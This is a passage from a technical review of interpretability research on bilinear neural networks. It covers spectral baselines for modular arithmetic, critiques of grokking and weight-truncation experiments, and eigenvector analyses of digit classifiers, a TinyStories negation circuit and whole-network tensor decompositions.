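whatever distribution the entries came from. We can integrate this density to find how many directions hold a given share of the energy. For a cut-off at x = 2 cos α, the directions above it make up a share (2α − sin 2α)/π of the total and hold a share (2α − ½ sin 4α)/π of the energy. With α = 1.164, these are 51% and 90%. With α = 1.389, they are 77% and 99%. The percentages are calculations from the law; Bordenave and Chafaï do not state them.

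The baselines for a centred 97×97 table are:

| Table | Directions for 90% of the energy | Directions for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal multiplication, nonzero answer | 86 | 95 |
| Random entries | about 49 | about 74 |
| Any table of rank 32 | at most 29 | at most 32 |
| Any sum of five cosine frequencies | at most 9 | at most 10 |

The ideal table needs more directions than noise does because its singular values are nearly all equal, so a lower effective rank doesn't mean that a network is closer to the correct operator. A higher effective rank doesn't mean this either, because a network can answer every question correctly using only a few frequencies and about ten directions.

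### A comparison of bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU networks

An informal post submitted to the forum LessWrong shows how easy it is to misread these numbers. The forum's automated filter rejected it under a rule against work that relies on language models, so its results are useful mainly as an example.

The author trained bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU networks on addition and multiplication modulo 97, using 90% of the data for training. Another task was to name the next node on a cycle of 400 nodes. All the networks had an embedding width of 32 and 64 hidden units, and training stopped once validation accuracy exceeded 99%. The main results came from one random seed, although the author reports that other seeds looked similar.

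| Measure | Bilinear | SwiGLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: entropy of the Fourier power (ideal 4.57) | 4.33 | 2.87 | 0.37 |
| Multiplication: directions for 90% of the energy | about 25 | close to ReLU | about twice the bilinear number |
| Cycle: average entropy of the predictions | 0.74 | 1.09 | 4.89 |
| Cycle: steps predicted perfectly | about 80 | about 50 | 1 |

The author concluded that the bilinear network learns a cleaner operator and that SwiGLU falls somewhere between the other two. (Manir and Rupa, in their study of activation functions, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a summary of the embeddings.)

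The bilinear network's 25 directions for multiplication are weak evidence of the low-rank solution that the author inferred from them, because the embedding width already limits the rank to 32. Within that limit, 32 equal singular values would need 29 directions, and a random 32×32 matrix would need about 16. The bilinear spectrum is therefore rather even, and its sharp drop probably marks the end of the available directions.

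The ReLU figure of roughly 50 directions is about what random entries would give in a full-sized table, so comparing 25 with 50 mostly compares two architectures with different limits. The ReLU table could still be orderly, because many orderly tables would have the same effective rank. (The post's summary also gives "90+" dimensions for ReLU, but not the share of the energy they hold.) Computing the same numbers for the untrained networks would have given a better baseline.

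The paper did not use Fourier analysis for multiplication because the multiplication table isn't circulant. Reordering the residues by discrete logarithm would have made it circulant and allowed a direct comparison of the structure.

### The entropy of a Fourier spectrum

For addition, the author took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each table, which expresses the table as a sum of waves exp(2πi(ua + vb)/97), each with its own power. The entropy measures how widely the power spreads over the pairs (u, v).

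The ideal table has all its power spread equally over the 97 pairs with u = v, so its entropy is ln 97, or 4.57. The bilinear network's entropy of 4.33 is close to that, but entropy does not measure which waves have the power. The ideal table for subtraction has 97 equal terms on the pairs with u = −v, so its entropy is also 4.57, but it gives the wrong answer to most addition problems.

The width limit makes the match even less convincing. A table that depends only on a + b has all its power on the pairs with u = v, and its rank equals the number of these pairs with nonzero power. At rank 32, its entropy can be at most ln 32, or 3.47. The bilinear network could reach 4.33 only by putting some power on other pairs, where the ideal table has none, so some of its apparent closeness to the ideal comes from this difference. Moving roughly a tenth of the power to those pairs and spreading it over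 many of them would be enough.

The average ReLU entropy of 0.37 has a different problem. Logits are real numbers, so the waves (u, v) and (−u, −v) always have equal power. Only the constant wave, (0, 0), has no partner. A table with no power in the constant has an entropy of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the average can be 0.37 only if the constant has most of the power in many of the tables.

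The constant is the average logit in the table. The post mentions centring for multiplication but not for addition, so the author may have left the average in for addition. Suppose a network uses six frequencies of equal strength, which would fit the post's description of five to seven strong peaks. If the average logit held 94% of the power, the entropy would be about 0.37. Centring would raise it to ln 12, or 2.48.

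The author also claims that the ReLU network did not learn the circulant structure, but the reported peaks do not support this. A sum of a few cosines of a + b − c, the form that trained networks often approximate, depends on a and b only through their sum, so it is exactly anti-circulant however few frequencies it uses.

A more direct measure would be the share of the centred table's power on the pairs with u = v. Both the ideal table and the few-frequency table would score 100%, and the subtraction table would score 0%. The entropy could then describe a separate property, how many frequencies the network uses.

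### Repeating a step around a cycle

For the cycle task, applying the softmax to the logits gives a matrix T of probabilities, whose columns give the predicted next node from each starting node. The correct matrix S moves every node one place forward. Raising T to the power k gives a prediction for k steps ahead. The bilinear network's predictions were perfect for about 80 steps and fell below 50% accuracy after about 110. The ReLU network was right 89.5% of the time after two steps, 11% after four, and no better than chance after five.

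The author attributed this to the ReLU network's diffuse predictions, which had an average entropy of 4.89 out of a possible 5.99. But diffuse predictions do not have to cause errors. Suppose T is correct except that it spreads a share ε of the probability evenly over all 400 nodes:

T = (1 − ε)S + εU,

where every entry of U is 1/400. Since SU, US and UU all equal U, the result after k steps is

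Tᵏ = (1 − ε)ᵏSᵏ + (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)U.

The second term gives every node the same probability, so the correct node always remains on top. If the correct node gets about 28% at each step, the entropy is 4.89, as in the ReLU network, and in exact arithmetic the top prediction never becomes wrong. (On a computer, rounding would eventually hide the tiny advantage of the correct node.)

A small leak in one direction does more damage. Suppose T gives 98% to the correct node and 2% to the node after it. After k steps, the probability of being exactly right is 0.98ᵏ, and the probability of being one node too far is k × 0.02 × 0.98ᵏ⁻¹, which is k/49 times as large. The two are equal at k = 49, and from k = 50 the top prediction is wrong for every starting node. Yet the entropy of each column is only 0.10, far below even the bilinear network's.

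Leaks in opposite directions can cancel. If the nodes just before and just after the correct one each receive 2%, the errors have no preferred direction and the correct node remains the largest entry. The repeated-step test therefore mostly tests whether the errors go in the same direction, which the entropy of the columns does not measure.

The scale of the logits also matters. In the example with the 2% leak, the odds in favour of the correct node are 49 to 1. Doubling all the logits squares the odds to 2,401 to 1, so the prediction stays correct for about 2,400 steps instead of 48. Doubling does not change the one-step answers, or the singular vectors, energy shares or Fourier entropy of the logit table.

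Networks that stop training at the same accuracy can have logits of very different sizes. The ReLU network may have learned a worse operator, or its predictions may just have been less confident when training stopped. Rescaling each network's logits to the same average entropy before repeating the step would help separate these explanations.

### When to measure the rank

Stopping at 99% accuracy is also a problem, because a network can keep reorganising after its answers are correct. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding in small MLPs trained on modular addition and multiplication. When accuracy on unseen pairs first rose, the effective rank was typically three to five times its final value.

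In these experiments, Truong fixed the overall size of the weights at different levels. At the moment of grokking, two networks with neighbouring levels had embedding ranks of about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first network, which never fully generalised, still had a rank of about 42, while the second had fallen to about 12. Measuring rank only at the moment of grokking would have missed this difference.

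The delay depended on the architecture. In a transformer without normalisation layers, 87% of the drop in rank had occurred by the time of grokking. Adding only normalisation reduced this to 25%. The rank of some MLP embeddings levelled off and then collapsed again, so even a long plateau did not guarantee that the rank had reached its final value.

Truong presents the delay as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, who had found that validation loss fell at the same time as the weights shifted to low rank. Yunis and colleagues tracked all the weight matrices in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and a 12-layer MLP trained on handwritten digits. Truong mainly measured the embedding, which may compress later than other matrices. The embedding is also a stored matrix, so its rank can fall without the operator changing.

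The role of weight decay is also unsettled. In Yunis and colleagues' small-data experiments, networks without enough weight decay neither grokked nor developed low-rank weights. When they used 90% of the data and no weight decay, the effective rank still fell as the network generalised. They also found that networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, had higher-rank weights than networks trained on true labels.

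A correlation of this kind does not show that low rank causes generalisation. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026), which tests a penalty that favours low rank, warns that even a rank collapse that came before generalisation would not establish causation. The order also differs between tasks. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), networks that learned about nested brackets had a small gap between their largest singular values when they grokked, and the gap kept growing long afterwards. The paper treats this gap as a consequence of grokking in the bracket task, but predicts that one direction will dominate before grokking in modular arithmetic.

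### Truncating the change in the weights

The strongest argument against low-rank explanations of grokked networks comes from a truncation experiment. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) trained 15 transformers, one for each combination of three sizes and five strengths of weight decay. Each learned to add, multiply and compute x² + y² modulo 97, with all layers except the final one shared between the tasks. All the networks generalised, with average test accuracies above 97%. (The paper cites work from February 2026, so the printed year is probably a mistake.)

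For every matrix in the shared layers, Xu took the change during training,

ΔW = W_final − W_init,

where W_init holds the random starting weights. Xu kept the 64 largest singular directions of each change, added the result back to W_init, and tested the network with its embeddings and final layers intact.

| Weight decay | 315,000 parameters | 580,000 parameters | 2.2 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
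| 0.1 | 67% | 87% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 38% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 29% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 3% | 8% |

Chance is about 1%. In the two smaller networks, 64 directions, half of the 128 available, hold about 90% of the energy. On average, reaching 90% took 44% to 52% of the directions, depending on the network, and reaching 99% took 77% to 80%.

Xu also tried a joint SVD, with each matrix's change as one row. Keeping half of its directions left accuracy at 1% to 11%. The only method that worked used copies of the network saved throughout training. Xu treated each copy as one long vector of changes and found the principal components of these vectors. Rebuilding the final network from the first five components was enough to reach 94% to 99% accuracy.

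Xu calls this a "holographic" encoding. In this interpretation, training follows a few directions through the space of all the weights, but the resulting algorithm depends on the full rank of every matrix. The crucial information lies partly in small singular directions that are coordinated across matrices. Analysing the matrices one at a time would then miss much of what the network does, so Xu recommends methods that follow the network's internal activity. Truong accepts that the small directions matter, and points out that a matrix with a low effective rank can still have many small but useful singular values.

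### The initial weights as an alternative explanation

The energy figures in the experiment are close to the random baseline of 51% and 77%, but differ partly because some of the matrices are not square. If each layer has four square matrices and two that are twice as long in one direction, the rectangular version of the law in *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013) gives averages of about 56% and 82% for pure noise. The measured spectra are slightly more concentrated than that, as one would expect from noise plus a learned part.

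This noise could come from the random initial weights, although weight decay left little of them directly. The optimiser, AdamW, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Xu used η = 0.001. With λ = 1, the smallest network took about 25,000 steps to generalise, so the share of the initial weights that survived directly was 0.999²⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹. With λ = 0.1, it took about 157,000 steps, and the surviving share was about 10⁻⁷. Even the largest network with λ = 1, which needed only 6,400 steps, kept less than 0.2%.

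The final weights therefore contain almost nothing of the initial weights W_init, so the change in weights includes −W_init. Adding the complete change to W_init cancels the random initial values, but adding a truncated change cancels only part of them.

In the extreme case where weight decay reduces a matrix to zero, the final matrix has rank 0, but its change from initialization is −W_init, which is pure noise and needs 51% of its directions to reach 90% of the energy. Adding only the strongest half of these directions to W_init leaves about 11% of the initial energy, so the result has random entries about a third as large as the original ones instead of zeros.

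Suppose a 128×128 matrix starts with random entries and a total energy of 128, and ends with exactly ten nonzero singular values, all equal to 1, for a final energy of 10. Truncating the change to rank 64 leaves noise in the reconstruction with an energy of roughly 14, more than the energy of the entire final matrix. The network could fail this test even though ten directions describe its final weights exactly.

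Leftover noise from the initial weights would explain why truncation does more harm at higher weight decay. The initial weights are always the same size, but stronger decay tends to make the final weights smaller, so the noise is larger in comparison. Xu found that the spread of energy was nearly the same at every strength of weight decay and inferred that strong decay moves essential information into the directions with small singular values. But if initial noise dominates the weight changes, their spectra should look similar regardless of what the network has learned.

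It would also explain the other two reconstructions. The initial weights of different matrices are independent, and long random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so no small set of directions can capture 12 or 24 of these matrices in a joint SVD. The components from the saved copies, however, span all the matrices at once. Weight decay alone would shrink the initial weights along a straight line towards zero, and one component can capture this movement for the entire network. That component has full rank inside each matrix because the noise it removes has full rank. It also contains one number for every weight in the network, so five components are a compact description only if one counts their coefficients and not the components themselves.

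One result fits the alternative explanation less well. In the largest networks, 64 directions are only a quarter of those available, so truncation should leave more noise behind. But at low weight decay, these networks did about as well as the smaller ones. Wider networks may tolerate more noise, but the explanation does not by itself predict how much.

Further tests in Xu (2026), *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, have the same ambiguity. Multiplying the change by 0.95 before adding it to the initial weights reduced accuracy to chance, and Xu took this as a sign that the solution occupies an extremely precise point. But the resulting weights are

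W_init + 0.95(W_final − W_init) = 0.95W_final + 0.05W_init,

so the test also mixes 5% of the initial noise back in. Removing the smaller half of the entries from the change had the same effect on accuracy. This returns half of the weights to their random starting values, which is quite different from setting them to zero.

The same paper contains evidence that some of the final matrices have very uneven singular values. In every grokking run that Xu examined, the leading singular values of the query matrices were nearly equal at first, but one direction came to dominate. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) describes the attention operator in one-layer transformers for arithmetic modulo 97 as effectively rank 2. For the networks trained on nested brackets in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the three largest singular values of a query matrix started at 1.39, 1.36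 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps of one run with weight decay, the largest was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. This matrix ended with almost exactly rank 1, but its change during training would still have had a broad, noise-like spectrum.

A network may still need the small directions in its attention matrices even when a few directions dominate, and the MLP matrices might behave differently. The direct test is to take the SVD of W_final itself, discard the small directions and run the network. Rangamani's recurrent network for modular addition passed this test with 12 to 32 directions kept per matrix. Yunis and colleagues tested larger image, speech and language networks by removing the smaller half of the singular values from the final weights of every layer except the last, and performance stayed close to the original.

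Xu's experiment truncated only the weight changes. A further test could truncate the final weights instead. If the networks still worked with 20 or 30 directions per matrix, the initial noise would be the better explanation. If accuracy collapsed even with 100 of 128 directions, the holographic interpretation would have strong support. A second test could leave the final weights intact and add only the noise that truncation would have left behind. A similar loss of accuracy would show that this noise is enough to cause the failure, even if the small directions hold no essential information.

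## Eigenvectors in image and language models

Pearce and colleagues checked their method on an image task with a known rule before applying it to problems like recognising a handwritten 5 or continuing a story, where nobody can write down the correct operator.

### Recovering a hidden rule

The task came from a challenge that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers in 2023. A network labelled pictures of handwritten digits True or False by a secret rule, and the researchers had to find the rule. The label was True if a picture closely resembled either one particular image of a 1 or that image with light and dark swapped. An earlier team had found the rule by combining several methods, but needed the original data set and a hint about what to look for.

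The eigenvector method doesn't work on Casper's network because that network isn't bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained their own network, with one bilinear layer, on the same task. They decomposed the matrix for True minus False and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the others at or close to zero. Its eigenvector, mapped back to pixels, shows the secret 1. Entries of one sign match the target, and entries of the opposite sign match the complement. This eigenvector alone is enough to perform the task. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit chance patterns in the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

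A four-pixel example shows why a single squared projection fits this rule. Suppose the secret image is (1, 1, 0, 0), so its complement is (0, 0, 1, 1). The direction w = (1, 1, −1, −1) has a dot product of 2 with the secret image and −2 with the complement, so both score 4 after squaring. The images (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) each resemble the secret image and its complement equally, and both score 0. A linear score can't place both images in the first pair above both in the second, because each pair adds up to (1, 1, 1, 1) and therefore gets the same total score.

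The network also needs a threshold. In the example, (w·x)² − 2 is positive for the two True images and negative for the two False ones. Pearce and colleagues found that biases helped greatly on this task, and the learned bias made a negative contribution. A layer without biases could instead subtract a multiple of the image's squared length, which would give all the other directions a small negative eigenvalue, but in practice the bias-free networks learned quadratic patterns in the data that generalised poorly.

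The test was favourable because the secret rule is very nearly a squared projection. The recovered image also describes the new network, which learned the rule from labelled examples, rather than the network in the challenge. One could audit an existing network this way by using it to label many images and training a bilinear copy on those labels, but the copy could miss anything the original does only on other images.

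### Handwritten digits

The digit classifiers have an embedding, one bilinear layer and ten outputs. For most digits, the leading positive eigenvector looks like a typical example of the digit or emphasises a characteristic curve. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but often contain a stroke that would turn the digit into another one. In classifiers for pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between the legs of trousers.

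Looking at one eigenvector at a time can be misleading. In the workshop paper *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues found that the images with the strongest response to the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. They expect the leading negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this effect. In the later study, one badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8. The network classified it correctly because the negative contributions were much weaker for 5 than for 6 and 8.

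However, the workshop classifier needs few of its 300 eigenvectors per digit. Keeping only the 10 with the largest eigenvalues for each digit, positive and negative together, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and this drop shrank roughly exponentially as more were kept. This test measures how well the truncated network still performs, which a count of directions at 90% of the energy does not. But even a linear model can largely solve handwritten digit classification, so the low rank is not very surprising.

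The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs. Between networks of the same size, their cosine similarity was 0.8 to 0.9, compared with typically about 0.04 for two random directions in a 784-pixel image. Their order was stable too, which suggests that their eigenvalues were far enough apart to keep the eigenvectors from mixing. Changing the network's width had a larger effect. In the workshop paper, the leading eigenvectors of the width-300 network had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6 with their best matches in a width-30 network.

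Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues showed in another way that a digit's interaction matrix reflects what the network has learned about that digit. They trained a classifier on photographs of the house numbers 0 to 4 and then added the other digits one at a time. After adding the 9s, they removed them from the training data and later returned them. The matrices for 9 from before the 9s were added resembled those from after they were removed. Both were nearly perpendicular to the matrices from when the network was training on 9s. For the network as a whole, comparing outputs or stored weights showed the change much less clearly.

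### Noise, overfitting and rank

Digit classifiers trained without regularisation have eigenvectors with large values near the edge of the image, where pixels are rarely active. These values probably reflect a few unusual training images. Adding random noise to the inputs during training removed them and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In the workshop experiments, adding noise between all the layers also raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Inspecting the weights can therefore reveal some overfitting that an accuracy score would not.

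The later paper contradicts itself about how noise affects the rank. Its main text claims that more noise produces a lower-rank spectrum, and cites an appendix. The appendix measures the number of important eigenvectors as

(Σᵢ |λᵢ|)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

which equals n for n eigenvalues of equal size. By this measure, input noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, and weight decay reduced it. The appendix is more credible on this point because it contains the measurement. It also suggests an explanation, that noise makes the network use more eigenvectors, each of which is more specialised and covers fewer pixels. Cleaner-looking eigenvectors and a lower rank are therefore separate properties, and a training method can improve one at the expense of the other.

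### Attacks built from eigenvectors

If the eigenvectors drive the classifications, one should be able to use them to change a classification. Pearce and colleagues tested this with adversarial masks, patterns added to an image to make the network misclassify it. They calculated the masks from the weights, without training anything or running the network.

Adding an eigenvector to the image also changes the image's dot products with other eigenvectors, because their pixel patterns overlap. Suppose two eigenvectors are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding v₁ to an image increases its dot product with v₁ by 1 and with v₂ by 0.6. The mask m₁ = (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with v₁ and 0 with v₂, so adding it changes only the image's dot product with v₁. Pearce and colleagues used the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, to calculate such masks for ten leading positive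 eigenvectors.

Even in a network trained with noise, masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels randomly rearranged, and made the network classify more images as a 3. For a network trained without noise, the researchers used only the outer edge of a mask, where each pixel is active in fewer than 1% of the training images. These masks also caused misclassifications, so the suspicious edge values in the eigenvectors were a real weakness.

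Because the decomposition is exact, a mask must change its eigenvector's contribution. The experiment shows that this change is large enough to alter the network's answers. It does not test descriptions such as "responds to the top stroke", and the mask for a 3 does not look like a 3.

### From words to features

In a language model, the simplest output direction is the one for a single token. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. For the word "swim", the eigenvectors mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb. They then subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", from the direction for "swim". One of the resulting positive eigenvectors responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in,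 such as rain and puddles. The leading positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes, the latter presumably because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit".

In deeper models, a layer mostly writes information for later layers to use, so its useful outputs are not necessarily words. Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors by combining a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents one recognisable feature. In their six-layer TinyStories model, the internal vectors had 512 entries and each dictionary had 2,048 features, of which 30 could be active at once.

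### The negation circuit

One feature in the model's fourth layer, which Pearce and colleagues call "not-good", becomes active at words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to follow. A second feature, "not-bad", does the same for "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

The not-good feature activates only when the text so far favours a negative word such as "bad" and the current word is a negation. In the interaction matrix, the entries that pair input features for one condition with those for the other are large, while the entries that pair features for the same condition are close to zero. The layer therefore approximately multiplies the two signals, so the result is large only if both are large.

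The spectrum is consistent with this. It has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66, both well outside the range expected from a random matrix with entries of the same typical size. As in the multiplication example, a pair of nearly equal and opposite eigenvalues indicates a product of two nearly perpendicular directions. If the directions are a and b, the sum of the eigenvalues is a·b = −0.04 and their difference is |a||b| = 1.28. The cosine of the angle between a and b is the ratio of these, −0.03, so the angle is about 92°.

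With negative sentiment alone, the contributions of the two eigenvectors nearly cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive contribution dominates. Pearce and colleagues approximated the feature using only these two eigenvectors. The correlation between the approximation and the feature's actual activity in text was 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 over inputs where the feature was active. A straight-line fit would explain about 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively, so the approximation captures the circuit's main behavior but misses much of the detail.

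They also acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit. The example shows that such a circuit can exist and that the eigenvectors can reveal it, but not how common such circuits are. The evidence is also less direct than for the adversarial masks, because they did not edit the two eigenvectors to see whether the model's predictions about negated sentences changed.

### How well two eigenvectors fit other features

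In a broader test, Pearce and colleagues compared the activity of many features with low-rank approximations. The features came from about two thirds of the way through the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These correlations cover only inputs on which the feature was active. Correlations for inactive features were generally lower, so the approximation predicts how active a feature will be better than whether it will be active at all.

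The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In the largest model, the researchers trained five autoencoders on the output of the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of the model's performance preserved | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
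| Average correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

All five cases used the same language model and interaction tensor, and only the output directions differed. Yet the average correlation more than tripled, while the usual measures of autoencoder quality barely changed. In the less trained autoencoders, the features fell into a high-correlation group and a low-correlation group, and longer training moved features into the high-correlation group.

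Longer training may find directions that the layer computes in a simple way. If so, the eigenvalues could help to judge an autoencoder. The result also means that a poor low-rank fit may be due to the dictionary rather than the model. The correlation was still rising at the last doubling, so 0.59 may not be the final value. These dictionaries were also four times as large relative to the model as those in the main experiments, which may be why their correlations were lower.

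### Limits of a single layer's eigenvectors

The dependence on autoencoders weakens one of the main attractions of the method, which is that the eigenvectors come from the weights alone once an output direction has been chosen. In a shallow classifier, the output classes supply the directions, but in a middle layer of a language model they come from an autoencoder trained on a particular collection of text, and any feature that this text never activated will be missing.

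Like singular vectors, eigenvectors have to be perpendicular even when the features are not. Suppose an output is (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)², where f₁ and f₂ are unit vectors at an angle of 60°. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the eigenvectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. The leading eigenvector is 30° from each feature, so it matches neither. Models probably represent many more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so most features cannot be perpendicular to all the others. The problem should be smaller for outputs like the not-good feature, which depend mainly on one product. Pearce and colleagues expect it to matter most when the spectrum has many large eigenvalues.

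One eigenvector can also combine unrelated features. For example, Pearce and colleagues would expect each eigenvector to contain four unrelated patterns if every digit in a data set occupied only one quarter of the image. (p·x)² + (q·x)² equals (p·x + q·x)² whenever one of the two dot products is zero, so if patterns p and q never occur together, the single eigenvector p + q gives the same result as separate eigenvectors p and q. Language has many such features, since any sentence contains only a tiny fraction of the possible words and topics.

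A large eigenvalue doesn't guarantee a large effect either. The average contribution of an eigenvector is its eigenvalue times the average of (v·x)² over the inputs. An eigenvalue of 10 with an average squared projection of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while an eigenvalue of 1 with an average squared projection of 1 contributes 1. The workshop paper therefore also ranked eigenvectors by their average contribution, which favoured those that resemble complete digits. For digits, the two rankings often agreed at the top, but in general one needs data to know which eigenvectors matter in normal use. The unused ones may still matter to an attacker, as the masks at the edge of the image showed.

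### Depth

With two bilinear layers, the output is a sum over eigenvectors of the second layer, Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·h)², where h is the output of the first layer. Each vᵢ is an output direction for the first layer, so it has its own interaction matrix and eigenvectors wᵢⱼ, with eigenvalues μᵢⱼ. The complete formula is

Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ·x)²)².

This is exact, but the eigenvectors form a tree that grows exponentially with depth. For a network of width 300, one output has 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, 90,000 in the layer before it and 27 million in the one before that. Keeping ten at each branch would still leave 1,000 after three layers, and the small errors from dropping the rest are not guaranteed to stay small.

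Even a small tree is hard to interpret. In a two-layer digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues usually found one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch contained sharp lines typical of a 6, and the negative branch contained vague shapes resembling a 6. They suggest that a digit that looks only a little like a 6 matches the vague shapes and so lowers the logit, whereas a real 6 also matches the sharp lines strongly enough to outweigh this effect. The positive branch also contained vague shapes unlike a 6, with eigenvalues of the opposite sign. Because the second layer squares the branch's output, an input that matches only these shapes also raises the logit. The researchers did not test their explanation, and they do not expect the tree to be practical for large models without improvements.

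### Decomposing the whole network

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the tree by treating a stack of bilinear layers as one large tensor. The method doesn't need to write this tensor out, because the layers already store it as a tensor network, a set of small tensors with instructions for multiplying them together.

The algorithm has three steps. The first goes through the layers from input to output, splitting each into a part with perpendicular outputs of unit length and a remainder, which it moves into the next layer. The second works backwards from the output. At each point between two layers, it calculates how strongly the rest of the network depends on each direction, and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. The third removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

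Analysing each layer separately can give different results from analysing the whole network. For example, a network's first layer might compute two products, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, with equal strength, while its second layer uses only x₁x₂. The SVD of the first layer finds two equally important directions, but only one affects the network's output.

Dooms and colleagues applied their algorithm to a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, which had internal vectors with 256 entries and an accuracy of about 85%. They removed about 70% of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with only a small loss. The effective number of dimensions, measured from the singular values, was:

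| Position in the network | SVD of separate layers | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The effective dimension is very low near the input because the first two layers are almost linear. Linear terms, which come from the constant input for the biases, make up about 90% of the size of their interaction matrices. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels with linear maps alone, which produced recognisable digits. When they excluded the constant, the effective dimension was about 14 throughout the network.

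This is good evidence that layer-by-layer analysis can make a deep network look more complicated than it is, but weaker evidence that depth is no longer a problem, because the shortcut to the pixels depended on the early layers being nearly linear. Dooms and colleagues expect that deeper networks may contain interactions across several layers that are harder to understand. Their algorithm ranks directions by their effect on the size of the tensor and gives no guarantee about the loss. Work on including the data in the decomposition is ongoing. Memory use grows with the cube of the width, so it becomes the main constraint for wide networks. A width of 256 requires about 17 million numbers per layer, and a width of 4,096 requires about 69 billion.

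In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) give a more theoretical argument for crossing layer boundaries. They point out that one can often rewrite a computation with more or fewer layers without changing the result, so layers need not correspond to meaningful steps. They propose searching for the simplest arrangement of parts that still computes the same function. This is a reason to look for decompositions like the one above, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the parts.

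Tensor networks have already made it practical to compare deep models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used tensor similarity to compare 101 copies of their two-layer language model saved during training. This method distinguished several periods of training, whereas comparing outputs or stored weights mainly separated the earliest copies from the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments detect changes better than they identify the components responsible.

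### Using features in place of eigenvectors

An interaction matrix Q can also be written in terms of a sparse dictionary of features from an autoencoder. Unlike eigenvectors, these features need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than dimensions. If fᵢ and fⱼ are two input features, fᵢᵀQfⱼ is the strength of their interaction for the chosen output. Pearce and colleagues used this form of the matrix to identify the sentiment and negation features in their circuit.

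With 2,048 features on each side of a layer, the complete list of interactions contains about 8.6 billion combinations of two inputs and one output. But only 30 input features are active at a time, so at most 465 different pairs, including each feature with itself, can affect a given output. The analysis is no longer exact, because the autoencoder does not reproduce the layer's inputs perfectly. It also depends on data for both the inputs and the outputs. Pearce and colleagues suggest looking for a sparse decomposition of the tensor itself, which could in principle find overlapping directions from the weights alone.

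### The cost of a bilinear model

All of these methods require a bilinear network, so their usefulness depends partly on how much performance one gives up. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories with three kinds of gated layer. (ReGLU is like SwiGLU, but with ReLU in the gate.)

| Final loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
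| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model has about 1.6% higher perplexity than the SwiGLU model, which reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. When they are trained for the same amount of time, the difference almost vanishes because the bilinear layer is faster to compute, although better software for the other layers could change this. In image classification, Dooms and colleagues found that their bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. With three layers, the bilinear network reached 85.4% and the ReLU network reached 87.3%. A linear model reached only 23%, so the bilinear layers improved accuracy substantially even though the early ones were nearly linear.

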